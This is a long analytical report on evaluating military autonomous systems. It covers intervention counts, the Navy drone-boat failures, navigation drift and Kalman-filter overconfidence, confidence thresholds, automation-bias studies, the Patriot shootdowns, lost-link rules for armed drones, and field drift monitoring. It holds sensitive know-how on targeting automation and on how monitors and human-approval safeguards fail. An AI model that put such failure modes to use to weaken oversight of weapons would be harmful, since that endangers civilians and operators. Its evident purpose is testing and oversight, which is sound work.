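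Testers usually count interventions, the times a safety driver has to take over. The count is easy to misread unless they also give the causes. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports eight interventions on a long route. Five happened because the robot's tyres slipped on wet ground, two because small trees stood in its sensors' blind spots, and one because the planning software smoothed out a pair of tight turns between trees. Better tyres or a limit to dry ground might have prevented the five slips but would not have fixed the blind spots.

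*TravSUITE* (2026) describes a trial of a full-sized vehicle on a snowy 1.4-kilometre course. It counts collisions separately from other interventions, on the grounds that better planning can often free a vehicle that has stopped making progress but cannot undo a crash. The distinction is useful, but a safety driver who brakes early will keep the collision count low however badly the software performs. Testers could reduce this problem by replaying each intervention in a simulator to see whether the vehicle would have hit something.

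*Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) provides the most informative comparison. Its software uses camera images to score distant openings in the terrain, so the vehicle can choose a direction before mapping the route. The researchers recorded the following totals over five courses.

| Method | Interventions | Total time (seconds) |
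|---|---|---|
| No scoring of distant openings | 16 | 504 |
| Earlier scoring method (LRN) | 8 | 506 |
| New method, trained on demonstrations only | 6 | 519 |
| New method, full version | 2 | 326 |

The earlier method was overconfident in places and drove into dead ends. The version trained only on demonstrations was too cautious, scoring some openings too low and staying on the main trail when it needed to leave. The gap between 16 and 2 interventions is too large to be luck, but the gap between 6 and 2 could be. Two equally good methods would split eight interventions at least that unevenly almost three times in ten.

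Even good terrain judgement can fail when the ground changes in ways a camera does not show. Boxan and colleagues' robot drove easily through 40 centimetres of fresh November snow but struggled in a similar depth of wet April snow, which did not pack down under its wheels. "Snow up to 40 centimetres" would therefore be a poor operating limit unless it also specified the kind of snow. The robot became partly stuck in snow 62 times over the year, but people were driving it most of the time, so these were mostly failures of the vehicle rather than its autonomy.

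### The Navy's drone boats

Autonomous boats have to deal with waves, other vessels and ground crews. In 2025 the US Navy had three failures off California while testing small autonomous boats, some of them for Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones quickly.

*When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post that repeats a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the first incident. In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats running Anduril software when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews spent the night towing them in and finished at 9 the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors complained that Anduril representatives had misguided the military, while the Navy said the exercise had been handled safely. Nobody has published the reason the boats rejected the inputs.

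On 23 June a drone boat capsized the boat that was towing it out of a harbour, throwing the towing boat's captain into the water. The Navy command responsible told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had started the drone's engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). Katrina Manson's book on Maven, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), reports that an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the drone's autonomous mode. In that mode the drone had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was still tied to the boat towing it.

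The software could not satisfy the rule without breaking the tow line, so the boat sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side. It later turned back towards the overturned towboat, for reasons that are still unclear. The rule was reasonable in open water, but whoever wrote it presumably never expected the boat to follow it under tow. Afterwards the boats got a physical button that blocks such commands and a clear display of their current mode. L3Harris, which made the software, said the operator did not work for the company.

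In July, one drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it from the side and went over its deck. Reuters published the video in August 2025 and cited a person with direct knowledge who blamed both this collision and the capsizing on software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The Pentagon's innovation unit then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

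| Failure in 2025 | Software | Communication | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, boats idle | Boats rejected inputs and idled | No cause published | Sailors said that contractors had misguided the military |
| June, towboat capsizes | Distance rule applied under tow | Remote message disabled the safety lock | Operator sent the message by mistake |
| July, collision | A fault while one boat lay stalled | Breakdown between onboard and autonomy software | Human error, details unpublished |

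None of the published accounts mentions position drift. A trial that measured only how closely each boat followed its route would have missed the faults in May and June. It might also have missed the one in July, though it is unclear why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one. To find such faults, testers and the crews who will operate the boats in service have to rehearse the routine parts of an operation, including towing, starting up, changing modes and losing contact. Testers also need to put a stopped boat in the path of a moving one.

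The Navy has continued to buy unmanned vessels. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026) reports that on 29 September the Navy announced contracts for 30 medium unmanned vessels, which are much larger than the boats in these tests. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, its unmanned ship Defiant added 1,000 nautical miles of autonomous ocean transit in 2025 and was in final acceptance trials of improved navigation software by March 2026. Even if Defiant had no faults over those 1,000 miles, that record would be compatible with an underlying rate of one fault about every 330 miles, and the miles were in open ocean, which is emptier than a harbour.

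### From an error budget to an operating limit

An evaluator sets the limit on position drift by subtracting the errors from other sources from the largest error the mission can tolerate. Suppose a supply drone must stay within 150 metres of its planned route because there are villages on both sides. The map may be wrong by 20 metres, wind may push the drone 30 metres off course, and its starting position may be wrong by 10 metres. That leaves 90 metres for drift between one map match and the next.

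| Drift rate | Distance before the error reaches 90 metres |
|---|---|
| 1%, the textbook example | 9 km |
| 3.6%, wheels and motion sensors in the forest | 2.5 km |
| 8.7%, the best camera method in the forest | 1.0 km |

Adding up the worst-case errors is cautious. Independent errors are rarely all large in the same direction, so engineers often combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would leave 145 metres for drift instead of 90. But these errors may not be independent, because the wind that pushes the drone off course also shakes its camera. The simple sum therefore seems the better choice near villages.

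These drift rates are averages, and many trips will do worse. The limit should be based on a rate that nearly all test runs stayed under. If the average is 1% but one run in twenty exceeds 2.5%, the limit should be 3.6 kilometres, where 2.5% drift reaches 90 metres, rather than 9. Testers also need to fly the full distance, because the forest errors were measured over at most 300 metres, which is too short for a small heading error to have much effect.

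The drone also needs a limit for places where the camera has nothing to track. With the accelerometer bias from the earlier example and an initial speed error of 0.2 metres per second, the position error grows by 30 metres in 60 seconds, 12 from the speed error and 18 from the bias. If the drone has already flown 2 kilometres with an error of 2.5% of the distance, that adds another 50 metres. An operating limit could therefore allow at most 2 kilometres between mapped landmarks and at most 60 seconds over water or unbroken snow, which would keep the total error to 80 of the 90 metres allowed. An operator can check both on a map before take-off. The limits would also have to specify the season and age of the map images, because the error could exceed 90 metres if the next landmark no longer matches its image.

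### Why a vehicle can be confidently wrong

A drone in flight has no independent record of its true position, so it has to estimate its own error. Most navigation software does this with a Kalman filter, which estimates each quantity and the uncertainty of that estimate. According to *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024), the filter on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity tracked its position, speed and attitude, as well as the biases of its accelerometer and gyroscope.

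The filter increases the uncertainty as the vehicle moves and reduces it at each map match. If P is the square of the current uncertainty and R is the square of the match's expected error, the filter moves its position estimate a fraction K = P / (P + R) of the way to the match and multiplies P by (1 − K). With an uncertainty of 100 metres and an expected match error of 20 metres, K is 0.96 and the new uncertainty is just under 20 metres.

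That calculation is the same whether or not the match is right. If the software matches the wrong street, 150 metres from the drone's true position, and the old estimate was exact, the new estimate will be off by 144 metres, with a stated uncertainty of 20 metres.

Engineers guard against false matches by having the software reject any that lie too far from the current estimate, often more than three times the expected difference. This tolerance widens the longer the drone flies without a fix. Here the expected difference is about 102 metres (the square root of 100² + 20²), so the software accepts a false match 150 metres away. Accepting it shifts the estimate, so a correct match arriving just afterwards will differ from the new estimate by 144 metres, five times the 28 metres now expected, and the software will reject it as an error.

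Repeated map matches can make a drone's reported position error too small. The simplest filters treat each measurement's error as independent, so 100 matches with an error of 20 metres each reduce the estimated uncertainty to about 2 metres. If all the matches use a map that is 30 metres out of place, the drone will report an error of about 2 metres when its actual error is about 30 metres.

In the forest, one of Boxan and colleagues' radar methods was designed to correct its drift by recognising places it had already passed. Over 48 runs it reported 9,860 matches, the vast majority of them false, and its average error rose by 44 percentage points. It accepted any match above a fixed confidence threshold, which was too low for a forest where one stretch of road looks like another. A camera method based on a neural network also made mostly false matches, but it gave each one a weight, so they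 did little harm. Its weights for nearby ground also fell in snow, when its errors rose. A vehicle's estimate of its own error can therefore be useful if testers have measured how well that estimate works in the same conditions.

Testers can measure the accuracy of the software's stated uncertainty about its position much as they measure a detector's calibration. For each moment of a trial, they take the circle that the software gives as 95% certain to contain the vehicle and check whether it did. The true position must come from separate equipment, because a reference system that uses the vehicle's own accelerometer may share its errors. Testers should score snow, darkness, water and old maps separately, and count wrong positions as well as breakdowns. Boxan and colleagues, for example, count only runs that stopped early in their failure rate and report large errors separately.

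Some trials should use a map that the testers know is out of date. If the stated error stays at 20 metres while the true error grows to 150, a rule that makes the drone turn back at a stated error of 50 metres will never take effect.

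## Deciding when the system must stop or hand over to a person

Target identification software needs rules for when to stop, just as a drone needs a rule for turning back when its position becomes too uncertain. Developers can make the software withhold an identification when the model's confidence is low, when an image looks unlike the training images, or when the mission goes outside fixed limits on area, time or target type. Then either a person has to handle the case or the vehicle has to handle it without human help.

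### Refusing the least confident answers

Software with a confidence threshold gives an identification only when the model's confidence score is high enough, and passes the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the software answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective error if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

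In a hypothetical example, a model makes 1,000 identifications, 200 of them wrong, and the software rejects the 400 with the lowest confidence. Conditions then shift. The model makes the same number of errors, but its confidence no longer distinguishes them from the correct identifications.

| | Answers given | Wrong answers | Selective error | Errors among the refused cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
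| No refusals | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | none refused |
| 400 refused, before the shift | 600 | 50 | 8.3% | 150 |
| 400 refused, after the shift | 600 | 120 | 20% | 80 |

After the shift, when the operator most needs the safeguard, the rule does no better than refusing 400 cases at random. The operator still sees 600 answers and 400 refusals, so the counts don't reveal the problem. In practice, the total number of errors would probably rise as well.

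A live system cannot wait to rank 1,000 results, so it uses a fixed confidence threshold, such as 80%. This can fail even more badly than ranking. The Air Force's missile detector was usually wrong when it reported 90% confidence, so an 80% threshold would have let those errors through.

The right confidence threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with a refusal. Suppose a wrong identification is C times as harmful as a refusal, and the chance that an answer is right is p. If refusing has a harm of 1, answering has an expected harm of (1 − p)C, so the software should answer only if p is above 1 − 1/C. If an error is 20 times as harmful as a refusal, the threshold is 95%. Because the model's stated confidence is used in place of the true p, the threshold is reliable only if that confidence is well calibrated.

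### Unfamiliar images and hard limits

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike those a model was trained on. In one common method, a neural network computes a list of numbers describing each image's features, and the software flags a new image if its list is too far from those of the training images. Developers have to choose the cutoff distance. If they set it so that 5% of ordinary images are flagged, a day with 10,000 ordinary vehicles produces 500 false flags, and operators may start to ignore the flags.

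Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include model uncertainty and unsafe outputs as well as unusual inputs. They also want developers to specify the immediate response to each alert, because an alert offers no protection without an agreed response.

A flag based on appearance can detect the first snow of winter or an unknown vehicle type, but not a change that doesn't affect how the images look, such as an army's use of captured tanks or the withdrawal of most military vehicles from a district.

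Hard limits apply whatever the model's confidence. A clock, for example, can end a mission after 40 minutes. A limit on area is nearly as reliable, but it needs an accurate position. If the vehicle may be 300 metres from its calculated position, the programmed boundary has to lie at least 300 metres inside the real one. A limit on target type is the weakest of the three because the software usually relies on the classifier to apply it, and the classifier may be wrong.

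### What a person needs in order to take over

Checking the 400 refused cases in the example would take 20 hours at three minutes each. An army without enough analysts will be tempted to lower the threshold or shorten the checks.

The person also needs information that is easy to read under stress. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire. An engineer on the project had argued in the 1970s for a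 display that showed the rate of change.

The crew got the answer wrong despite having correct data in front of it, so the cause was not excessive trust in a machine. The error is a reason to test whether operators can read the display in the time they will have.

### Experiments on automation bias

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide errors from over-reliance on a machine into errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation.

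*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured errors of commission among 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 civilians of similar age and education. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

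In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets also knew more about AI, and the researchers surveyed the civilians three years earlier.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they said it was still in testing (4.6%). They barely distinguished between AI and human advisers. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Officers may give a well-tested model the same extra trust after conditions have changed and its test results no longer apply.

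The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This finding looks doubtful because the 516 cadet rounds it rests on seem to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and no reason to change it. The figure is almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had.

Better evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier quotes in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. It also reports that features explaining the system's output reduced the aversion. An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026),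 by a researcher on what appears to be the same project, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. It argues that claims of automation bias in targeting are often made without evidence.

An officer who is reluctant to approve recommendations is not necessarily good at catching errors. One who distrusts every recommendation equally will reject good ones along with bad ones. If explanations make people more willing to approve, testers need to check that this happens only when the system is right.

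In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) found in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that AI labels had no significant effect, in either direction, on trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. The 81 trainees watched videos of a person approaching friendly troops. Some videos carried a correct label, some a wrong one and some none. The first 54 trainees watched clear footage. The other 27 watched a darkened, blurred version, and the labels again had no significant effect.

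The object the person was holding mattered much more. In clear footage of someone in military clothing, with a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% if the object was a rifle and 32% if it was an oddly shaped camera. Correct labels made no measurable difference, so the software did not prevent an error that people made without it. The sample was too small to rule out an effect of wrong labels in poor visibility, where the estimates for wrong labels and no labels differed by 18 percentage points.

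In both the West Point and the Australian experiments, participants could see the object for themselves. The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Armies could require the same of operators where time allows, but an operator who sees only a symbol on a screen has nothing to compare it with.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003 (local time), during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its two crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading directly for the battery. The system sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot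 crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

Several things had gone wrong before that minute began:

- The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
- The Tornado's equipment for answering the query had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about.
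- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

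*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, explains that commanders then had units put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. This was supposed to give people a second look before any launch.

On 2 April (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003), interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its own radar detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot. The safeguard failed because the order's effect depended on a setting that the officer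 did not know about or had forgotten.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage or deaths. But the board also found that the identification query performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units did not share a common picture. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have identified about four aircraft as missiles, in addition to the nine real missiles.

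The board recommended more operator control. Hawley reports that the Army later accepted that the system is not always right and taught crews to question its classifications, but did not lengthen training substantially. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests. A general described the crews' task to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that people can stay alert for it.

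More human control can also make a system too slow to do its job. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is on its way, so the decision in effect removed the Patriot from combat.

### Whether human approval is enough

Some argue that human approval is a sufficient safeguard because software only advises, so its errors harm nobody until a person acts on them. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain" and AI that controls it. A person can also notice things outside the model's data, such as a funeral procession, and can answer for the decision. The experiments somewhat support this view, since cadets mostly resisted wrong advice and Israeli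 personnel were wary of the machine.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did everything this argument requires. They considered the track, followed the rules and decided to fire. Their decision added little protection because almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misidentified it. The same problem arises when an analyst checks a target against an outdated map, the kind of error behind the strike on the school in Minab. The Patriot crew could not have identified the aircraft just by trusting the system less, but they might have if they had waited.

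Approval also comes late in the process. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that software can narrow the options before a commander knows that anyone has made a choice. An officer who reviews a list of 50 suggested targets may catch a wrong one, but cannot see a better option the software left out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The Aegis display and the Patriot's broad missile criteria are examples of such conditions.

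Human approval therefore seems worth requiring but not sufficient. It helps most when the person has a separate source of information, enough time to use it and real freedom to refuse, all of which an evaluator can check. Officers reportedly spent twenty seconds on each junior suspect marked by Lavender, which would rarely be enough to consult a second source, although Kahn and colleagues think that report was probably wrong. If any of the three conditions is missing, the evaluator should judge the system as if it acted alone. Hawley draws much the same conclusion from the Patriot, writing that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated.

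### When the radio link is lost

A drone that has lost its radio link cannot hand over control to a person, so it has to follow instructions that its operators gave it before launch. Each of the usual instructions carries a risk.

| Behaviour | Best suited to | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A reserved route home and enough energy to fly it | Position drift takes it off the route, or its own side shoots it down |
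| Loiter | A short interruption | It uses up the energy for the return flight, and an opponent has time to find it |
| Land | Empty ground that someone has surveyed | It hits people or falls into enemy hands |
| Continue | Tasks that do little harm if the situation changes, such as mapping | Nobody can cancel the mission |

A drone that flies home after losing its link and fails to answer a radio query risks being shot down by its own side, as the returning Tornado was by a Patriot. Jamming that cuts the link may also block satellite positioning. With drift of 2.5% and no landmarks to correct it, a drone would be 500 metres off after 20 kilometres. Planners therefore have to reserve a route wide enough for that error and tell their own air defence units about it.

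Loitering needs a time limit. Suppose a drone is 20 kilometres from base, flies at 60 kilometres an hour and has energy for 40 minutes, including a ten-minute reserve. In still air the return takes 20 minutes, so it can loiter for ten. Against a headwind of 20 kilometres an hour, the return takes 30 minutes and it has to leave at once. The software can calculate the limit in flight if it has a good wind estimate, but people have to choose the reserve beforehand.

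Continuing is hardest to justify for an armed drone. A person approves a strike based on what is known at the time. Twenty minutes later, a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be almost 17 kilometres away, and a bus could be standing in its place. Commanders can reduce the risk by making approval expire after a few minutes and limiting it to a fixed object at a surveyed location. No one is available to approve a new target, so every refusal by the software has to mean "do not attack". Even with that rule, the invented model's 50 errors in 600 answers would be far too many.

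If drones turn back whenever they lose their link, an opponent who knows this can send them all home by jamming it. That is a real military reason to let them continue. It may justify letting an unarmed drone finish a survey, or an armed one complete an attack on a fixed site that a person has just approved, but it is a much weaker reason to let a drone choose new targets in a town.

Before launch, whichever behaviour they choose, commanders have to fix the area, the latest time, the permitted targets and the longest wait, because nobody can correct these limits afterwards. They also have to decide which rule takes priority if two conflict, for example when the only route home crosses a forbidden area. Testers can look for such conflicts by cutting the link at unannounced points in a trial, including during a turn, close to the boundary and while satellite signals are also unavailable.

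## Detecting falling performance in the field

Commanders can set stopping rules before a mission, but over months of use they also need to know whether the system still performs as it did in testing. In war, nobody confirms the identity of most objects that a detector marks, let alone those it misses. A unit therefore has to infer a fall in accuracy from indirect signs and from the few objects whose identity someone does confirm.

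### Feedback from strikes and inspections

Patrols and analysts mostly examine what the detector marked and a commander thought worth attacking, so those few objects are not a random sample. Statisticians call such data "selective labels". *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the civilian example of bail, where a court learns whether defendants reoffend only if a judge releases them. In a small constructed case in the same paper, everyone the model accepts turns out well, so fitting the model to those cases alone produces the most extreme setting allowed.

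The table shows the effect for an imaginary district with 200 military vehicles, where the enemy begins to cover them with nets.

| | Before the nets | After the nets |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles found | 180 | 100 |
| False alerts | 40 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 82% | 71% |
| Share of military vehicles found | 90% | 50% |

A unit that checks only alerts sees the share that are correct fall by 11 points, while the share of vehicles found has dropped by 40 points. If civilian traffic also fell by 45% that month, false alerts would drop to about 22, and the unit would see no change.

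Wrong strikes are hard to count too. Footage from the air may confirm that a strike destroyed a vehicle without showing whose it was. If 12 of 100 strikes were wrong and reviewers identified only four of the errors, the record would show an error rate of 4%. The 2019 strike in Syria in which Barakat lost his arm would count as a success by the US military's account but as an error by his.

Collecting more of the same feedback would not correct either bias. Someone has to inspect a random sample of places where the detector found nothing, and reviewers need a third category, "identity unknown", so they do not count doubtful strikes as correct.

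### Comparing recent images with a reference sample

Images are plentiful even when ground truth is scarce, so many monitoring methods use images alone. The developer keeps a reference sample of images from the conditions in which the system passed its tests, and the software stores the list of numbers the network uses to represent each one. In the field, the software does the same for a batch of recent images, called a window, and a statistical test compares the two sets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares one number from the list at a time. It calculates the share of images in each set that fall below each possible value, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. If 50% of reference images and 80% of recent images fall below the same value, the largest difference is at least 30 percentage points, far more than chance would produce in two large samples.

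Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried shift-detection tests on aerial images. They trained three networks on one collection and ran them on two others that different teams had gathered. On one of these, the smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% and the best network's from 99% to 91%. They then ran tests from two free software libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally revealed the shift more often. One test did well with only 16 images, while another rarely raised an alarm until the window grew. A buyer needs to know how often a test raises an alarm on ordinary windows as well as on shifted ones, since a test that always raised an alarm would detect every shift.

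Out-of-distribution detection judges each image separately, so it needs no window, but it was much less reliable here. Given one shifted and one ordinary image, the best of six methods rated the shifted one as more unusual 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the methods misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. These ratings may help an analyst choose which images to look at first, but they are weak evidence that the model's performance has changed.

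Almansour and Tonguz were looking for what would suit a drone's limited computer, but they ran the experiments on a server's graphics processor. They also timed only the detection step, not running the network or collecting the window of frames. Collecting the window can take much longer than the computation. A camera that records 30 frames a second fills a window of 64 in about two seconds, but nearly all the frames show the same scene. If the drone reaches a new scene every ten seconds, collecting 64 different scenes takes almost 11 minutes.

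*Defining a Reference Architecture for Edge Systems in Highly-Uncertain Environments* (2024) points out that teams with broken or jammed connections can rely only on the devices they carry. For these teams, a monitor and its reference data must fit on those devices, and the monitor must run without slowing the detector.

### Watching the model's confidence

A model's confidence often falls on unfamiliar images. Software can measure this with entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over the classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model with two classes has an entropy of 1 when it gives each class 50%, and 0.08 when it gives one class 99%.

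DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty*, a guide for engineers, applies this to a widely used object detector. It measures the normal variation by comparing the entropy values of two samples of 200 everyday photographs from the same collection. It divides the difference for each new sample by that variation. A third sample from the same collection scored 0.20, and 200 drone images taken over the sea scored 3.43. The method clearly works for a change that large, but the change from street scenes to open water is far greater than the change from summer to autumn.

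Monitoring a model for falling confidence fails when the model is confidently wrong. The Air Force's missile detector was confidently wrong, so a monitor might have found nothing unusual. The method also requires models to measure their uncertainty, and Moore wrote in 2023 that most computer-vision systems at the front did not.

In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) detect failures by measuring disagreement between versions of a model. Their software generates many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, all plausible given the training data, and counts how often each one disagrees with the deployed model. It records the highest disagreement rate for each of many ordinary samples and raises an alarm when the highest rate for a new sample exceeds nearly all of those. The device does not have to store the training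 images, which suits a small drone. The method is meant to ignore harmless changes, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that it does so under certain assumptions about the change. A unit would need ground truth to check whether those assumptions hold.

Users can help detect falling performance by correcting a detector's output. *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, by Garcia-Rubio and Heck, describes a system, developed with the US Army Research Laboratory, that combines the detector's confidence with users' corrections. It computes a "Drift Avoidance Value" for each kind of target, such as tanks or people, to alert users when performance declines. In one test, the researchers had a detector trained on thousands of images process 200 more. Users corrected its output, and accuracy rose by 3% after the researchers retrained it on the corrections.

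Retraining on 200 images takes little effort for a useful gain of three percentage points, if the gain is real. On a test of 200 images, that gain would be six images, and at an accuracy of around 85%, chance alone typically moves the score by 2.5 points. If the researchers tested the detector on the same 200 images they used for retraining, the gain also partly reflects memorization of those images. Users who correct the detector see the same picture it does, so they will not correct its error if a decoy fools them too.

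### Harmless changes and invisible harm

Reliably detecting that images have changed does not show that the model is performing worse. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, trained a model on Californian census data to predict people's income and applied it elsewhere. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in Washington and 27.8% in South Dakota. Similarly, when trees lose their leaves in autumn, every image of a forest changes, but military vehicles under the trees might become easier to find.

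Developers can estimate how a change affects a model's performance by reproducing it on images they have already labelled. If recent images are hazier, they add similar haze to the old test images and score the model again. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers first have to find out whether the world has changed or something has gone wrong with the data, since the two can look alike. Haze could come from real fog, which may call for a different model, or from a fogged lens, which needs cleaning. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally gave better estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would improve it. Developers cannot use this approach to reproduce a change that nobody has identified, such as a new kind of camouflage.

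Performance can also fall when the images and the model's output look unchanged, as when an army starts using captured enemy tanks. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) simulates an extreme case where the predictions and their frequencies stay the same while the correct answers reverse. A procedure that relied on all its past labels acquired no new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. When the researchers made old labels count for less over time, accuracy recovered to 68%. They therefore reserve some labels for regular checks even when nothing seems to have changed. For an army, this means continuing to send patrols to confirm identifications during such periods.

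Cao's method uses changed inputs only to decide when to get more labels, and only wrong answers among the labelled cases can raise an alarm. In tests on two census tasks, the best rule that used only past labels to make that decision took between 3.4 and 19.5 times as long to detect harmful changes that also altered the inputs. The gap was widest when labels were scarcest, because a unit that checks one case in 100 may have to wait 99 cases after a change before it learns anything.

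The method has two weaknesses that matter in war. In Washington, where the model performed better than in California, the changed inputs triggered label requests for more than 99% of cases. An army would have wasted patrols checking a detector that was working well. And when Cao changed the correct answers but not the inputs, the input trigger missed the change in all 500 runs of the hardest test, while a rule based on past labels missed it in only two. A combination of the two rules missed it in 49, which seems a reasonable compromise for a unit that cannot predict which kind of change it will face.

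### Limiting false alarms over months of use

If a unit runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every day for a month, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%, even if nothing has changed. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeats it for long enough.

Sequential tests keep a running score that people can check after every case while holding the risk of a false alarm within a set limit. One way to build the score is to treat it as money staked on a series of bets that are fair if the model's error rate is acceptable. Suppose the acceptable rate is 15% and the unit fears that it has risen to 25%. The score starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by 5/3 when the model gets a labelled case wrong and by 15/17 when the model gets one right. If the true error rate is 15%, the average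 multiplier is exactly 1 (0.15 × 5/3 + 0.85 × 15/17), and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the unit keeps checking. If the error rate is 25%, the score typically grows by 3.4% per case and reaches 20 after about 90 cases.

The score falls while the model performs well. After 100 cases at a 15% error rate, it would typically be about 0.05, and a later fall in accuracy would take far longer to raise it to 20. Cao's software therefore never lets the score carried into the next case fall below 1. This catches later changes sooner, but the score will now eventually reach any threshold even if accuracy never falls, so the guarantee can only limit how often false alarms occur. With a threshold of 1,000, a false alarm takes at least 1,000 cases on average, but confirming a rise in the error rate to 25% takes about 200 labelled cases instead of 90.

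Monitors that compare images have a similar problem if their reference sample keeps growing. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that some sequential methods rank each new image among all those seen so far. After a change, the changed images join the pool, so later ones begin to look normal. The paper favours a fixed reference set, with an allowance for its limited size. An army should update its reference sample only after someone has confirmed that the model still works on the new images.

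### How long it takes to confirm a fall in accuracy

Suppose a detector identified vehicles correctly 85% of the time in testing, and a commander wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 75%. An evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the feared one, the number of labelled cases needed is roughly

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

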